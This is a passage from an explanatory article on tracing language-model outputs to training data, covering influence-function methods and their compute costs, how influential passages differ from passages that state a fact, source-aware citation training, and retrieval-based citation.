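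The formula is only a rough guide for a language model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that it assumes training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. Retraining with a different random seed can also change the result of removing a document. And deleting one document at a time misses the effect of a group, such as 1,000 copies of a press release.

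The calculation also has to be simplified, because the Hessian for a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries. EK-FAC, which Ruis and colleagues used in the study of factual and mathematical questions, treats the network's layers as independent and approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with smaller tables. Other methods, such as TRAK and TrackStar, compress every gradient by random projection so they can store and reuse it for later questions.

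### The cost of tracing influence

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 50 billion parameters, but only for a few outputs and a small part of the training data. Ruis and colleagues also had to work with a sample, because ranking the whole corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model.

Storing compressed gradients makes larger searches possible. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) scored all 365 million passages in the training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. The index took up 87 terabytes for a corpus of only 160 billion tokens. *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) used up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method and traced the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter model, but it searched only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.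 OLMoTrace searches more than 800 times as many documents.

Much more accurate estimates are possible, but they take more compute. *MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through the entire training process and predicts the effect of removing data almost exactly. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this calculation takes about as much compute as training the model and must be repeated for each query. Checking estimates by retraining also takes a lot of compute, about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

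### Influential documents and documents that state the fact

The documents that most affect an answer are often not the ones a reader would accept as evidence for it. Chang and colleagues compared their influence method, TrackStar, with BM25 on about 5,400 facts. They measured the effect of each passage the methods found by training the model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

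| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Word search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but worse at finding passages that influence the model's answer. Many of the passages TrackStar found contained only one of the two names in the fact. For example, a passage that repeats "English" many times makes "English" a more likely answer to any question about language. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and with longer training. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar advantage for word search, with BM25 finding 87% of the supporting examples for Llama 3.1 8B and the best gradient method finding 26%.

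Sindlinger and colleagues tested how much a model depends on the sentences that state a fact. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and identified the test facts it had learned. They then trained a second model without the sentences that name both the subject and the object of those facts. They also removed sentences that name just one of the two, unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

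These percentages imply that the first model got about 660 facts right. The second model missed 261 of those and got the other 400 or so right, along with about 160 that the first had missed. One reason for the new successes is that removing a name such as "Warsaw" also removes a likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Some supporting sentences may have escaped the filter, and models can sometimes guess a fact from related ones. Still, a right answer is weak evidence that the model learned it from a sentence stating the fact.

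For facts that did depend on the removed sentences, 19% of the ten most influential sentences named both subject and object, and 66% named only one. Grammatical rules were easier to trace to particular sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with words such as "anymore" in the negative contexts they require, accuracy on that rule fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance.

### More support can make tracing harder

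In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that two attribution methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, found a smaller share of the documents supporting a fact when there were more of them. A method for measuring support should work at least as well when there is more of it. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as functions that always return the same value, and wrote between 1 and 50 differently worded documents for each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%.

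One cause is the vanishing gradient in the coin example. When a model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p ÷ (1 − p)]. At a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, even if that token states the fact. A second cause is that most methods average over the whole document, so the many irrelevant tokens outweigh the few relevant ones.

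Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds gradient and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, the share rose from 1% to 100%.

This is a large improvement in ranking documents, but ranking them is easier than counting how many support a fact. Yu and colleagues checked how many of a fact's N supporting documents were among the N highest-ranked. Their test therefore requires knowing N, which a support signal would have to estimate.

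### Support for reasoning

An answer that comes from a learned rule may have no single supporting document. Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. The influence also varied less between questions, so it depended less on whether a particular document was in the sample.

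The most influential documents often explained a method. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included a formula or program for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were about ten times as common among the top documents as in the training data.

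The sample behind these results was 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the corpus, and could have missed rarer documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the sample did include documents with answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and those documents did not rank highly. For a sum such as 4,817 + 2,906, a list of influential documents would therefore include many that each contributed weakly, and nobody has shown how to convert those contributions into an amount of evidence.

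### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can also attach an identifier to each document before training, so that the model learns to connect facts with sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) did this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 short documents about invented people. They first trained the model on all the documents with their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite sources, and tested it on the other half.

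When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers. When the identifier appeared only once per document, the model cited poorly, apparently because it had linked the identifier to the whole text instead of to each fact. It did better if it recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

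Citing real documents is harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as identifiers. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on documents followed by their titles was asked about scientific papers, only 2.4% of its citations were correct. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 93% for answer accuracy on the same questions, but none of its citations matched the right paper.

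Huang and colleagues then added generated questions and answers. Some gave a title and asked about the document's contents, and others required the model to state facts from several documents and cite them. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6%. In a separate test on the fictional documents, they compared this method with simply training on the titled documents for longer:

| Model's task | Longer training | Generated questions and answers |
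|---|---|---|
| Name the title, given the full document | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Name the title, given a question and the model's own answer | 6.0% | 54.2% |

A model can therefore memorise which title belongs to a text without being able to use that knowledge when it answers a question.

A correct citation can also be a lucky guess. On questions based on Wikipedia, 20% of the model's citations were correct even without training on the titled documents, partly because the title is often the name of the thing in question. Guessing explains less of the result for the fictional documents, where on average 207 other titles were closer in meaning to the question and answer than the correct title was.

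Neither study tested whether a model cites more sources for better-supported facts. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in only one document, and Huang and colleagues scored short answers against a single correct source. If a model always cites one document, its citations don't show whether a fact has one source or fifty.

### Retrieval when the user asks

Many chatbots that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation instead. When the user asks a question, software searches the web or a document collection and adds the results to the prompt, and the model writes an answer based on them. If the model did not learn in training which way the chapel door faces, the search might find a page with the answer.

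That page is new evidence, and it may be more useful than any information about the training data to someone who only wants the right answer. But it does not show what the model learned before the search, because the same page could turn up whether the training corpus contained fifty pages about the chapel or none. The model may also ignore the page, answer from memory and cite the page anyway.

Huang and colleagues compared citations from memory with citations retrieved by search. The retrieved ones were better when the search returned good results and worse when it returned poor ones. Systems that combined both kinds generally did best.

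### Closed corpora, copies and synthetic text

The greatest practical obstacle is that companies often keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it or calculate gradients on it. Outsiders can use a public corpus as a substitute, but its counts may differ greatly from those in the private one. A company could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own data and report the number of matches without publishing the text.

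Copies raise phrase counts but lower the influence of each document, and software that detects copies tends to miss reworded ones. Synthetic text makes this problem worse because it is often generated to reword existing documents. Huang and colleagues generated 2.75 billion tokens of questions and answers from 390 million tokens of documents. A search of the combined corpus would find far more statements of each fact, although no new source had reported any of them. Developers could avoid this overcounting by recording which documents each synthetic text came from and counting the text and its originals as the same evidence.
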